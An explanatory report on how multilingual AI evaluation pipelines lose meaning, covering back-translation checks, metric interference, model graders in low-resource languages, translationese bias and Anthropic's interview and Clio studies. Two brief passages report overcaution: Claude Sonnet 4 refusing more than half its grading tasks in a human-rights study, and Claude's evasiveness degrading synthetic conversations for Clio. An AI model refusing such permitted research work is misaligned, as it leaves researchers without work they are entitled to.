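The psychologist Richard Brislin, who helped establish back-translation in cross-cultural research, warned in 1970 that the two English versions can match even when the translation is poor. One reason is that both translators may have learned to pair the same two words even though they aren't equivalent, so the English word comes back unchanged and the difference in meaning stays hidden. Survey researchers later came to prefer team review, in which translators and people who know the questionnaire discuss the translated text itself.

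Two human translators may share some of these rules, but the overlap is likely to be much greater when one machine translates in both directions.

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) tested how readily models approve of government actions that restrict human rights. The test was in eight languages, and they used back-translation to check it. GPT-4.1 wrote 144 scenarios in English, and Google Translate translated them into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Romanian, Russian, Spanish and Zulu. Eleven models responded to the scenarios. GPT-4.1 then rated their open-ended responses from 1 (strong rejection) to 5 (strong endorsement), after translation into English where necessary. Most models were noticeably more willing to endorse restrictions in Chinese and Hindi. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

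GPT-4.1 was therefore both builder and grader. The eleven models include GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are from the same family. The paper lists GPT-4.1 among the models tested but reports no results for it. GPT-4.1 also helped check the scenarios it had written, rating 70 of the 72 severe restrictions as severe but only 29 of the 72 mild ones as mild.

To check the translations, Samway and colleagues translated the scenarios back into English and compared them with the originals using two scores. For semantic similarity, a small language model converts each text into a list of numbers, and the score measures how closely the two lists match. The other score, ROUGE-1, measures how many words the texts share. A perfect match scores 1 on both.

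| Language | Average similarity | Lowest similarity | Average word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.955 | 0.876 | 0.825 |
| Chinese | 0.952 | 0.838 | 0.763 |
| Romanian | 0.942 | 0.814 | 0.812 |
| Hindi | 0.938 | 0.771 | 0.762 |
| Arabic | 0.935 | 0.599 | 0.761 |
| Russian | 0.922 | 0.144 | 0.750 |
| Zulu | 0.812 | 0.540 | 0.578 |

Samway and colleagues considered the translations robust in almost every language and advised caution with Zulu. Chinese had the second-highest similarity. But the paper prints one scenario in English, Romanian and Chinese, and both translations contain errors that change its meaning.

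In the English version, a hurricane has left much of the country "without power", meaning electricity. The Romanian translation, *fără putere*, and the Chinese, *méiyǒu quánlì*, refer instead to strength or authority. The Chinese version also mistranslates "order". In English, officials want to protect order in the emergency shelters, but *mìnglìng* means an order that somebody gives. A machine would probably translate these words back as "power" and "order", so the English would look right, which is the problem Brislin described. The mistake about power also matters for this study because the models had to judge what the government may do, and a country without authority is in a different kind of emergency from one without electricity.

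The Romanian text has another error. In the English, the government argues that surveillance "deters criminal activity". The Romanian verb is *determină*, which normally means "determines" or "causes", so the government seems to be arguing that surveillance causes crime. A person who read the back-translation might notice this, but a similarity score probably would not reflect it much, because the error affects only one of about 160 words in the scenario.

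One scenario is enough to show that translations with serious errors can pass this kind of check, but not to show how common such errors are or whether they contributed to the differences between languages.

The scores can also be wrong in the other direction. One Russian scenario had a similarity of only 0.144, although word overlap was at least 0.656 for every Russian scenario. At least one of the two measures is almost certainly wrong about that item, and someone would have to read it to find out which.

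Samway and colleagues checked the grader more thoroughly by having two graduate students in machine learning rate 100 responses on the same scale. GPT-4.1 gave exactly the same rating as one student in 80% of cases and as the other in 62%, and was within one point in 97% and 98%, respectively. The students agreed exactly with each other in only 56% of cases, less often than GPT-4.1 agreed with either of them, which is good evidence that GPT-4.1 could apply the scale to English text. The team also had a practical reason to use it, since they had first tried Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and it refused more than half of the time.

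Gemma 3, a Google model, rated responses in the original language and in English translation as a test of whether translation affected the ratings. The ratings were similar for most languages, but translated Zulu responses seemed more favourable to restrictions than the originals.

Neither of these checks covers the scenarios the models received. If a scenario was mistranslated, a model could respond sensibly to the mistranslated version, and GPT-4.1 could rate that response correctly. The result would still look like a difference in the model's attitudes between languages.

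### Automatic quality scores

A team can also score a translation directly with an automatic metric. COMET, one of the best known, uses a multilingual language model to compare a translation with the source text and a human reference, and related versions work without a reference. These metrics usually agree fairly well with human ratings, but they become less reliable if the team has already used them to choose the translation. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this problem metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*.

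Normally, a metric M calculates an estimate of quality, q, as

q = M(x, h(x), r)

where x is the source text, h(x) is the translation and r is the reference. Under interference, this becomes

q = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

because a metric M′ has influenced the translation. M′ can be M itself or another metric with similar weaknesses. The translation then has its high score partly because the team selected it for features that the metric rewards, whether or not they make the translation better.

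For example, a team might generate 20 translations of a polite reply and keep the one that scores highest on a quality metric. If the metric overrates smooth, simple sentences, the chosen translation may have dropped a polite hedge. Scoring it again with the same metric will give the same inflated result. A different metric will also score it too highly if it overrates smooth sentences.

Pombal and colleagues measured this effect by generating 20 translations of each sentence and using a metric to select one. For English into Chinese, selecting with COMET raised the average COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4. Scores on chrF and BLEU, two simpler metrics that compare the wording of a translation with a human reference, fell by 3.5 and 4.3 points respectively.

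Pombal and colleagues then used BLEURT, another neural metric, to choose the translations. The average BLEURT score rose and the average COMET score fell slightly. Despite that fall, the results for individual sentences show that COMET was not a safe check on BLEURT. Choosing with BLEURT distorted the relationship between COMET and chrF in the same way as choosing with COMET itself, though less strongly. Pombal and colleagues attribute this to most neural metrics having similar data and designs, and therefore similar biases.

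Language models used as judges have the same problem. When Prometheus 2, a model trained to grade text, chose between translations from Chinese into English, the average rating it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

Human ratings from WMT24, a 2024 translation competition, confirm that the inflated scores can mislead. One system, which used the metric COMET to choose its translations, came first in all eleven language pairs on automatic metrics but not in the human ratings. Replacing COMET with another metric would not have solved this. COMET scored 0.828 out of 1 for how well it reproduced the human comparisons between this system and the others, and three other neural metrics scored about 0.82. chrF, which has less in common with COMET, scored only 0.60. A very different metric can therefore reduce the shared bias and still be a worse check.

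A metric can also favour one style of translation even when nobody has used it to select translations. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* used xCOMET-XXL without references to compare three versions of MMLU in five languages. DeepL's translations had the highest median score in every language, ahead of the human-edited Global-MMLU versions. DeepL's translations may be better, but the study suggests that small differences in phrasing and grammar may instead suit the metric. A team that kept whichever version scored highest would have discarded the human corrections without knowing which explanation was right.

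Pombal and colleagues propose a partial remedy, MINTADJUST. It learns how COMET scores normally relate to those of other metrics, using translations that no metric has influenced, and then predicts the COMET score an affected translation should have received. Among the strongest systems in WMT24, this raised agreement with human comparisons from 0.678 to 0.685, but across all systems the result was almost identical to that of ordinary COMET. The method also requires knowing which metric caused the interference. Because it relies on other metrics, it cannot correct for a loss of meaning that none of them detects.

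## Processing pipelines tested on material from the same model family

The processor can lose meaning even when the test item is good. Where this happens may depend on whether the processor translates answers into English first or reads them in the original language.

### Translating first or reading the original

A pipeline that translates responses first gives the classifier only the English wording, even if the classifier's model can process the original language well. A Japanese respondent might decline an AI decision by saying *AI wa chotto...*, literally "AI is a little...", and leaving the rest unsaid. If this is translated as "AI, a little", the classifier may label it as mild support.

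This design leaves a record of the English translation, so a bilingual reviewer can compare it with the original and find out whether the translation or the classification went wrong. A team can also use another developer's model to translate.

A pipeline that reads the original text keeps its hesitation and level of politeness. But if the category definitions are in English, the model still has to match a Japanese reply to an English description of "accepts", and it may do this without writing out any intermediate steps. A reviewer who finds a wrong label then can't tell whether the model misread the phrase or misplaced the boundary between categories. The team can ask the model for an explanation, but the explanation may contain the same misreading.

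Running both designs on the same answers can expose some errors. In the human rights study by Samway and colleagues, for example, Gemma 3 rated Zulu responses differently in translation and in the original, so at least one set of ratings was probably wrong. But if one model performs every step, it may misread *kekkō desu* the same way both times, and the two designs will agree.

Summaries carry a further risk because they can leave a person out altogether and still read well, whereas a classifier usually has to label every answer.

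### Speeches from the European Parliament

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, compared the two designs on 1,242 real speeches from 50 debates held in 2005 and 2006, when the Parliament still published official translations of its transcripts. Five models summarised each debate in English, once from the official English translation and once from the original multilingual transcript. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and two small open-weight models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3.

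Each model used four methods, for a total of 2,000 summaries. In two methods, the model received the whole debate at once, with or without an instruction to give all speakers equal attention. In the other two, it first summarised each speech by issue, position, argument and proposal, then combined the results in one or two steps.

To test whether the finished summary preserved a speech, the researchers gave the summary to another model, Alibaba's Qwen3, and asked it to reconstruct what that speaker had contributed. They compared the reconstruction with the original speech using BERTScore, which represents the words of both texts as lists of numbers and matches each word with the most similar one in the other text. Precision is high if the speech supports the reconstruction's content, and recall is high if the reconstruction covers what the speaker said. The main score combines the two. If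 a summary omits a speaker, Qwen3 has nothing to reconstruct and the score is close to 0.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the reason for scoring speakers separately with an invented debate in which three people discuss spending money on doughnuts.

| Summary of the debate | Score for the whole summary | Average score by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Two speakers' opinions swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
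| One speaker left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Correct paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Scored as a whole, the summary with the swapped opinions beats the correct paraphrase. Scoring by speaker puts them in the right order.

In the real debates, speaking order mattered most. When a model summarised a whole debate at once, it tended to represent speakers in the middle least well, and Phi-4 and Gemma 3 omitted many of them. GPT-5 was the least affected. Asking for equal attention to each speaker made no significant difference to this bias, but summarising each speech first reduced it, especially when the summaries were then combined in two steps.

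Both Claude models also represented non-English speeches clearly less faithfully than English ones, and summarising each speech first mostly did not help. After adjusting for speaking order, Cunningham and colleagues found a penalty for lower-resource languages across all five models, using the number of Wikipedia articles in a language as a rough measure of its resources. But when they estimated scores for a speech in the middle of a debate, they could not detect a language penalty in Phi-4 or Gemma 3, because those models' scores were already so low. Equal scores across languages can mean that a pipeline is losing nearly everyone's contribution, so an auditor needs to check the scores as well as the gaps between them.

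### What could explain the language penalty

The researchers expected the penalty to disappear when the models worked from the official English translations, but it remained. They suggest the translations may have lost information, because the Parliament often translated through a third language. If so, part of the penalty arose before any model processed the text.

The scoring method could also produce this pattern. BERTScore compares an English reconstruction with the original speech, which may be in English or another language such as Estonian, and uses a small multilingual language model to represent the words. If that model produces lower scores for matching texts when their languages differ, every non-English speech will lose points, whichever transcript the summariser used and however well it did. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that such models are limited for low-resource languages,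 for which they also had few speeches.

A test could compare each reconstruction with the official English translation, so that both texts are in English. If summaries made from those translations still showed a penalty, the multilingual scoring model would be an unlikely cause.

The measure avoids family preference for Claude because Qwen3 comes from a different developer than any of the summarisers, and the researchers deliberately kept it out of the summarising. To test the reconstruction step, they had four models, including Qwen3 and an older Claude model, reconstruct 147 contributions. The resulting scores correlated at 0.74 or higher for every pair of models. Three experts also checked Qwen3's reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate.

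Neither check covers the comparison across languages. The experts judged whether Qwen3 had correctly extracted what an English summary attributed to a speaker, not whether the summary was true to the original Estonian. The four models' scores all depended on BERTScore, so if it handled Estonian poorly, that would have affected them all in much the same way and might not have lowered the correlations.

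BERTScore is also a crude measure of meaning. In the doughnut example, the correct paraphrase scored only 0.06 higher than the summary with two opinions swapped. A summary that kept the speaker's topic and vocabulary but turned a polite objection into support could still score well. The study gives good reason to suspect that Claude-based summaries represent non-English speakers less faithfully, but it does not show how much of the measured penalty is real.

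### Interviews that Claude conducted and classified

Anthropic's interview study used Claude at more stages than this. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview about what they wanted from AI and what worried them, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. A version of Claude called Anthropic Interviewer conducted the interviews. Anthropic says that Claude drafts an interview guide, researchers revise it, and Claude then interviews each participant in their own language, adapting its follow-up questions to their answers.

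Claude-powered classifiers then used the transcripts to assign each person one main hope and any number of concerns, and to rate their overall sentiment towards AI from 1 to 7. Claude also picked representative quotes, and human reviewers checked those chosen for publication to remove identifying details.

Having a model conduct the interview can prevent some errors and create others. If Claude took *kekkō desu* as consent and asked what the person liked about the idea, the respondent could correct it, and the transcript would include the correction. But a very polite respondent might go along with the question. The transcript would then appear to show real support, and even a Japanese reader might struggle to tell what the person had first meant.

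The published results compare views of AI across regions. Overall, 67% of participants had a positive view, defined as a rating of 5 or more, so raising a rating from 4 to 5 would make someone count as positive. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 18% of respondents expressed no concerns, compared with 8% in North America. Anthropic suggests several reasons why people in poorer countries were more positive. For instance, Claude users there may be unusually enthusiastic early adopters, and AI may not yet have visibly affected their work.

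Classification errors would have to differ greatly between regions to create the gap in concerns by themselves. If only 8% of people in each region really had no concerns, the classifiers would have to miss every concern raised by about 11% of the other respondents in Sub-Saharan Africa and make no such mistakes in North America. Participants raised 2.3 concerns on average, so the classifiers would often have to miss more than one concern per person. Many people in Sub-Saharan Africa may also have answered in English, which is an official language in Nigeria and Uganda, among other countries. Smaller errors could still account for part of the gap. This calculation isn't evidence that the classifiers made such errors, but it shows how accuracy figures for each language would help a reader judge the comparison.

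The main report gives no accuracy figures by language and refers readers to an appendix for its methods. *Compacting*, in the newsletter benn, quotes the appendix as calling the classifiers "hand-validated". People therefore checked at least some of the output, which provides outside evidence. How strong this evidence is for Tamil or Yorùbá depends on whether the checkers read those languages and how many transcripts they checked in each.

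The newsletter also reports that Anthropic interviewed 112,846 people and discarded about 32,000 interviews as "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal". A filter like this needs a separate check for each language. If people in some places tend to give strangers shorter answers, a rule against minimal answers could remove more of their interviews.

Anthropic has described a human check in more detail in the appendix to a different study, of conversations that included personal advice and coaching. Three raters labelled 11 conversations separately, then discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. Anthropic then measured how often human raters agreed with Claude, for example about whether Claude had pushed back against the user.

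Other researchers have found such checks worthwhile. The survey firm Langer Research tried Claude Opus 4 on open-ended survey answers in the summer of 2025. It reported misclassified responses and an "inability to perceive tone or directionality". A pipeline needs to perceive both to recognise a polite refusal. Staff had to supervise the tool so closely that it did not save work. Soria's *High Agreement, Different Stories* compared eight models with human coders on 3,200 survey responses. Overall, the models agreed with the coders less than the coders agreed with each other, although they came close on simpler tasks. These results cannot be applied to the study of 81,000 interviews, because neither test used its classifiers and newer models may do better.

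Anthropic's follow-up analysis, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), provides some indirect evidence that those classifiers detected real differences in what people said. Claude inferred people's occupations from the same interviews and judged whether they saw their own jobs as under threat. The researchers compared these judgments with a separate measure of each occupation's exposure, based on how many of its tasks people already use Claude for. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned a threat to their jobs three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter, a pattern that random labels would not produce.

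This is still weak evidence about any particular language. A pattern across occupations could appear in the combined data even if the classifiers did badly in Georgian, because a small group of misread interviews would hardly affect it. In other parts of the analysis, Claude inferred both variables from the same transcript. For example, the researchers found that people who reported large gains in speed were more worried about their jobs, but a single misreading could distort both labels. Anthropic warns that its inferences from contextual clues could be wrong and recommends confirming the findings with structured surveys. If people ticked a box for their occupation or level of concern, no model would have to interpret their answers, although someone would still have to translate the questions properly.

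### Clio and the conversations Claude wrote for it

Anthropic published results by language for its test of Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations. According to *Clio*, people chose 20 broad topics, such as financial planning, and a version of Claude trained to be helpful without the usual refusals divided these into narrower subjects. Claude wrote opening messages on each subject, with the language, tone and length varied at random, and continued the conversations as if replying to a real user.

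In Clio, Claude 3 Haiku summarised each conversation, software grouped similar summaries into clusters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the clusters. For the main test, the researchers supplied the 20 original topics and had Clio assign each cluster to one of them. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. For Georgian, the figure was 92.7%, with about 92 of 1,262 conversations misplaced.

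In ordinary use, Clio has to create its own broad categories. The researchers also tested this and judged the results by inspection. Most of the categories were sensible, but Clio put many questions about geopolitics in a category for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

A test like this is good at finding faults in the pipeline. The researchers fixed each topic before Claude wrote the conversation, so they could compare the final category with a known label. If Haiku wrote a misleading summary and Sonnet built on the mistake, the conversation would end up in the wrong category and the score would fall. The score would also fall if a prompt worked only in English or if the clustering merged unrelated subjects. Known labels have an advantage over asking another model whether the output looks right, because they can expose a mistake that two steps of the pipeline share.

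The label records only what the team asked Claude to write, so it cannot reveal a mistake that Claude and the pipeline share. If the team asked for a polite refusal in Georgian, someone has to read the Georgian to find out whether Claude wrote one.

Clio's developers ran into a related problem with the writer when they made a second set of 19,488 artificial conversations, on harmful or unethical subjects. Accuracy dropped to 84%, which they attribute partly to Claude's evasiveness. This affected the processing and made the conversations worse. Some categories also overlapped. In this case the writer's limitations lowered the score, so the researchers noticed them.

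The 94% figure applies to real conversations only to the extent that they resemble the artificial ones. Suppose that 80% of real conversations are similar enough for it to apply, and that the other 20% contain dialect, slang or indirect phrasing that Claude did not produce. The pipeline would handle 94% of the first group correctly, which is about 75% of all conversations. Its overall accuracy could therefore be anywhere from about 75%, if it fails on the entire second group, to about 95%, if it gets that group entirely right. Generating more conversations in the same way would make the 94% more precise but would not narrow this range.

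The range is probably narrower for broad topics than for opinions. *Clio* reports, for example, that elder care and ageing are more common topics in real conversations in Japanese than in other languages. The artificial test reasonably supports that kind of finding, but it gives much less support to a claim about whether Japanese users welcome AI in elder care.

Anthropic also checked Clio on real conversations. Reviewers read 200 of them alongside Claude's summaries, half drawn at random and half from conversations that safety tools had flagged. They judged 96% of all the summaries accurate, and 93% of those in the random half. The most common fault was leaving out some of the user's requests in long conversations. This is better evidence than the artificial test of how Clio handles what people actually write, but the results are not broken down by language. A language that accounted for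 1% of conversations would appear about once in a random sample of 100, so a sample of this size could not establish how well Clio works in most languages.

Privacy makes larger checks difficult. Only a small number of Anthropic's employees can read users' conversations, and only for limited purposes. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which three outside groups used a related tool, Anthropic Insights, to study their own questions. The groups received aggregated results without the raw conversations, so a Georgian speaker in one group could not have compared a label with what the user had written.

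## Model graders and languages they know poorly

A model grader usually works from the person's original answer, the pipeline's output and a rubric. Some teams add a reference, such as a human-written summary.

A grader can check whether a summary preserves the meaning of an answer only if it understands the original. Suppose a woman answers the housing survey in Yorùbá with a proverb about a chief who rules on a quarrel without hearing both sides, and the pipeline summarises her answer as "She would accept an AI decision if an official could review it." A grader that understood the proverb would reject this summary. One that recognised only a few of the words might well give it full marks, because the English is clear and many people attach that condition to AI decisions.

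Translation researchers already guard against an extreme form of this problem. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) note in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* that scoring methods without a reference can give high scores to fluent output in the wrong language, so they told their model judges which language the output should be in.

A reference makes grading easier because the model can compare two English texts instead of interpreting Yorùbá. The verdict is then no more reliable than the reference, which may come from an English item whose Yorùbá translation has a different meaning.

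### Grading the original or an English translation

A team that doubts its grader's Yorùbá could have the answer translated into English first, but this adds another step where a model can lose the meaning. If the team reuses the pipeline's own translation, the grader can't detect a translation error because it doesn't receive the original Yorùbá. It might detect the error if a person or an unrelated model translates the answer instead.

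Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tested translation as one of nine ways to prompt a judge. They used four open-weight judges (Aya Expanse, Gemma 3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5) and collected more than a million scores in 27 languages, 18 of them low-resource. For part of the study, they compared the scores with human ratings of 12,565 machine translations from a collection for under-resourced African languages. Averaged over the four judges, the correlations for four of the methods were:

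| How the judge worked | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| In the role of an expert evaluator for the task and language | 0.40 |
| From the original text, with English instructions | 0.37 |
| From the original text, with instructions in the same language | 0.36 |
| From its own English translation of the text | 0.27 |

Every judge's scores correlated less with the human ratings when it translated the text into English first than when it read the original with English instructions. But the human raters were assessing translation quality, which includes fluency, and a judge can't assess a text's fluency from its own English translation. The correlation might drop less in an audit concerned only with meaning. None of the correlations is high enough to justify trusting a single verdict.

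The judges' scores also depended on the language of the rubric. When Mehrabi and colleagues translated the instructions into the language of the text, Gemma's average score rose by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, while Aya's fell by 0.32. Aya's scores for the same Yorùbá texts fell by 2.16 points. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated instructions, so poor wording may explain part of these changes. Even so, if a team translated its rubric halfway through an audit, that alone could change a country's results.

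### Whether a grader is consistent across languages

A good grader should give an answer the same verdict whether it is written in Spanish or Telugu. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse this way in 25 languages. The five datasets used had matching items in several languages and covered question answering, mathematics, translation, summarisation and dialogue. The models marked each answer as correct or incorrect and, in a separate run, graded it from 1 to 5. All the answers came from the datasets' answer keys, so a perfect grader would have approved every one.

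To measure consistency, Fu and Liu used Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement among more than two raters. They treated one model's verdicts in each language as a separate rater. Kappa is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, the share of verdict pairs on the same item that match. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 if the judge always agrees with itself across languages and 0 if it agrees only as often as expected by chance. For example, a judge that marks 90% of answers as correct has an expected agreement of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If its verdicts match in 88% of pairs, kappa is 0.06 / 0.18, or about 0.33.

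Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3, but the values in their main results average lower, at about 0.24 for correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for grades. Agreement with the English verdicts tended to be higher for European languages. On one question-answering dataset, kappa between English and either Spanish or German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. For Llama's verdicts on mathematics in English and Telugu, it was 0.002. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya, which its developers trained specifically for multilingual use.

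A low kappa can give an exaggerated impression of how often verdicts change. The published accuracy and kappa figures are enough to work out roughly how often a judge's verdicts matched between two languages:

| Judge and task | Correct answers approved | Matching verdicts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question answering | 97.7% | 96% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, question answering | 92.0% | 91% | 0.37 |
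| Llama 3.3, question answering | 79.0% | 69% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o, summarisation | 65.6% | 79% | 0.54 |

GPT-3.5 has a low kappa in the first row although its verdicts matched 96% of the time. It approved nearly everything, so chance alone would produce about 95% agreement. Its kappa is low because the few answers it rejected were mostly different in each language. Mehrabi and colleagues found the same effect in their own scores for reference answers, with kappa falling towards zero despite high raw agreement. Llama's result is worse because its verdicts differed in almost a third of pairs.

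The last row has the highest Fleiss' kappa in the study's main results, yet GPT-4o rejected about a third of the reference summaries. Fu and Liu suggest that GPT-4o may apply stricter standards. Whatever the reason, it was wrong about many summaries by the test's own standard. A grader can be perfectly consistent across languages and still be wrong, for example if it reads every polite refusal as consent in all of them.

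The accuracy figures measure how often a judge rejects good answers but not how often it approves bad ones, which is the mistake that matters most in an audit. Every answer in the test was correct, so a judge that approved everything would have scored 100%. Fu and Liu explain that matching sets of wrong answers are hard to obtain in many languages.

The test also assumes that the versions of each item mean the same thing. If a translator turned "wrong" into the French word for "false", a judge that understood both languages well might correctly give two different verdicts, which would lower its kappa.

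### Ranking systems and judging single answers

The WMT25 shared task, organised by Kocmi and colleagues, compared model judges with human raters on outputs of varying quality. The organisers gave the judges the raters' instructions and asked for scores from 1 to 7. In one part, raters scored the responses of 16 models to 46 open-ended requests in ten languages. In another, they scored summaries of product and restaurant reviews written in several languages.

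The best judges ranked whole systems well but did much worse on individual responses. For open-ended responses, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 put 95% of pairs of systems in the same order as the human raters. For pairs of responses to the same request, the best judges matched the human preference or tie only about 57% of the time. That is low, even though guessing would usually score below 50% because there are three possible outcomes.

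| What the judges assessed | Best score for ranking systems | Best score for single outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended responses | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Summaries | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Translations | 0.83 | 0.49 |

Random mistakes largely cancel out over hundreds of responses, which helps a judge rank systems. But a judge that scored only fluency could also rank them correctly, because strong models tend to write both more fluently and more accurately than weak ones. Kocmi and colleagues raise this possibility for the summaries, where GPT-4.1 gave perfect scores to almost all the output of between four and nine of the models. An audit of an elicitation pipeline usually concerns one system, and the team wants to know which answers that system misread, so a judge's success at ranking systems is little help.

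The human ratings also revealed problems that the automatic ones had missed. For translation, the organisers ranked systems by combining three trained metrics with the scores of two model judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. Human raters gave much lower ratings to translations into Egyptian Arabic, because the models had mostly written Modern Standard Arabic. They also found that DeepSeek V3 did badly in Serbian, which the automatic ranking had not shown. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organisers compared the wording with human translations instead of using their main metrics, because nobody had established that those metrics were reliable in these languages.

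The human ratings used as the standard for summaries also depended partly on a model. Raters had to know English and the language of the summary, but not the languages of the reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated the reviews into English, although raters could also view the originals. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the highest human ratings for its summaries. It may well have deserved them, since it also led on most other tasks. But if both Gemini models misread a Turkish review in the same way, a rater who knew no Turkish would have seen a summary that matched the translation.

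### A preference for text that reads like a translation

A preference for translationese may also skew a grader's scores. Translationese means features that mark a text as translated, such as wording and sentence structure carried over from English. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether model graders prefer translationese to text written by people.

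They chose ten high-, ten medium- and ten low-resource languages from Belebele, a collection of reading-comprehension tests, and took 200 items in each. They made a second version of each item by back-translating it with Meta's NLLB, and kept the two versions within 5% of each other in length so that a judge's bias toward long answers would not affect the result. The judge chose the better version twice, with the order reversed the second time.

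Their measure of bias severity is

S = Σ 𝟙[yᵢ = 1 and ȳᵢ = 1] / Σ 𝟙[yᵢ = ȳᵢ]

yᵢ is 1 if the judge prefers the machine version of item i in the first order and 0 if it prefers the human version. ȳᵢ records the same choice in the reversed order. The symbol 𝟙 counts the items that meet the condition in brackets. Suppose a judge prefers the human version both times on 120 items, prefers the machine version both times on 30, and changes its mind on the other 50. The 50 drop out because position seems to have decided them, and S is 30/150, or 0.2.

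For GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues found very little bias in high-resource languages and much more in low-resource ones. The measure's name is slightly misleading, because a judge with no preference would score 0.5. A judge that scored 0.2 would choose the human version four times out of five. A rise from 0.1 to 0.4 could mean that the judge has a stronger preference for translationese, or that it can no longer tell the two versions apart.

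A second condition is easier to interpret. Here, the researchers added an error to the machine version, so a competent judge should always reject it and score 0. They report these results for the model they later retrained, a member of Alibaba's Qwen3 family:

| Type of text | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to open-ended requests | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
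| Reading-comprehension tests | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

For open-ended answers, the score was 0.05 in Japanese and 0.47 in Yorùbá. The model therefore chose the faulty answer in Yorùbá almost as often as the good one, about what guessing would produce.

This result may have little to do with translationese. Zhang and colleagues give three Chinese examples of the second condition, and in two of them the faulty text matches the human text except for the planted mistake, so those pairs test whether a judge detects an error. The result is no less worrying for an audit, because a grader that misses obvious errors in Yorùbá will also miss the pipeline's errors.

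The first condition is also open to question, because the supposedly back-translated Chinese in the examples uses stiff literary words, such as *nǎi* for "is", which do not come from English. If other items are similar, the experiment may partly measure how judges react to odd or old-fashioned wording. The human versions may also contain translationese, because the researchers accepted good human translations as well as original writing.

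Zhang and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that models learn mainly from English and represent other languages in relation to it, so they may favor text that they represent similarly to English. To test this, the researchers measured how closely a judge's internal representation of each version matched its typical representation of English. The judge chose the machine version more often when that version was the closer match.

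The second proposed cause is predictability. A model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment in a text, and average surprisal is low when those probabilities are high. The researchers calculated surprisal with an English translation of the text as context, then divided the machine version's value by the human version's. A ratio below 1 means the machine version is more predictable. Ratios were lower when the judge preferred the machine version.

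Both findings are correlations. Easy sentences could be closer to English, more predictable and better translated without either of the first two features influencing the verdict. The researchers also trained a judge to separate these features from the ones it used for grading. Targeting both features lowered its bias score from 0.42 to 0.15. This fits their explanation, but the training could have improved the judge in other ways, and the result does not explain why GPT-4o behaved as it did.

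*A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) has better examples of translationese. It contains 600 lines from film and television subtitles that the translation system OPUS-MT translated awkwardly, each with a more natural version written by a native speaker. In one, a character says of a house, "It's got good bones". OPUS-MT translated this word for word, which loses the meaning. The natural Swedish version says the house has a good frame.

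Kunz and colleagues measured which version each model assigned a higher probability, adjusting for length, rather than asking it which was better. This tested something close to Zhang's second cause. The 16 models were fairly small, with at most 12 billion parameters. Without the English line, the best model gave the human version the higher probability in 58% of cases, and most did so in about half or fewer. Every model did so less often when the prompt included the English line and asked for a translation. The best model's share fell to 49%, but rose back to 57% with five preceding lines of dialogue as context.

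Models don't know Swedish especially poorly, so they can favour literal wording even in languages with plenty of training data. The effect of the English line also matters for audits, because auditors often show a grader the English source next to the translation. This lets the grader compare meanings, but may lead it to rate a literal translation as more natural than it is. These results concern probabilities rather than grades, however, and a large model with clear instructions might do better. Model translators are also improving. The annotators considered GPT-5's version as acceptable as the human one in about 40% of cases, even though the lines had been chosen for being difficult.

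### Why translated test items make this worse

A team that uses a model to approve its translated test items may keep the literal ones. If a Yorùbá speaker replaces a stiff sentence with a natural one, the grader could score the correction lower. The audit set would then lose the expressions that speakers had added to test whether models would misread them.

The bias can also affect grading directly if the pipeline writes summaries in the respondent's language, since the grader may give extra credit to a summary that sounds like English. A category such as "accepts" has no style and would avoid this problem. But the grader still has to read the reply, and a reply translated from English is probably easier for it to read than one written by a real respondent. A team that validated its grader on translated items could therefore overestimate how well it grades real answers.

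Tests of judges offer some support for this. M-RewardBench is a translation of an English test in which a judge has to pick the better of two responses. *MM-Eval* (2026) poses a similar task in 18 languages, but its developers designed it around problems specific to multilingual text instead of translating an English test. They found that judges were "unfair and inconsistent" in lower-resource languages. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o on both tests and on the English original of the translated one:

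| Language | Translated test | *MM-Eval* |
|---|---|---|
| English | 86.0% | 78.5% |
| Japanese | 86.5% | 74.5% |
| Arabic | 84.5% | 70.5% |

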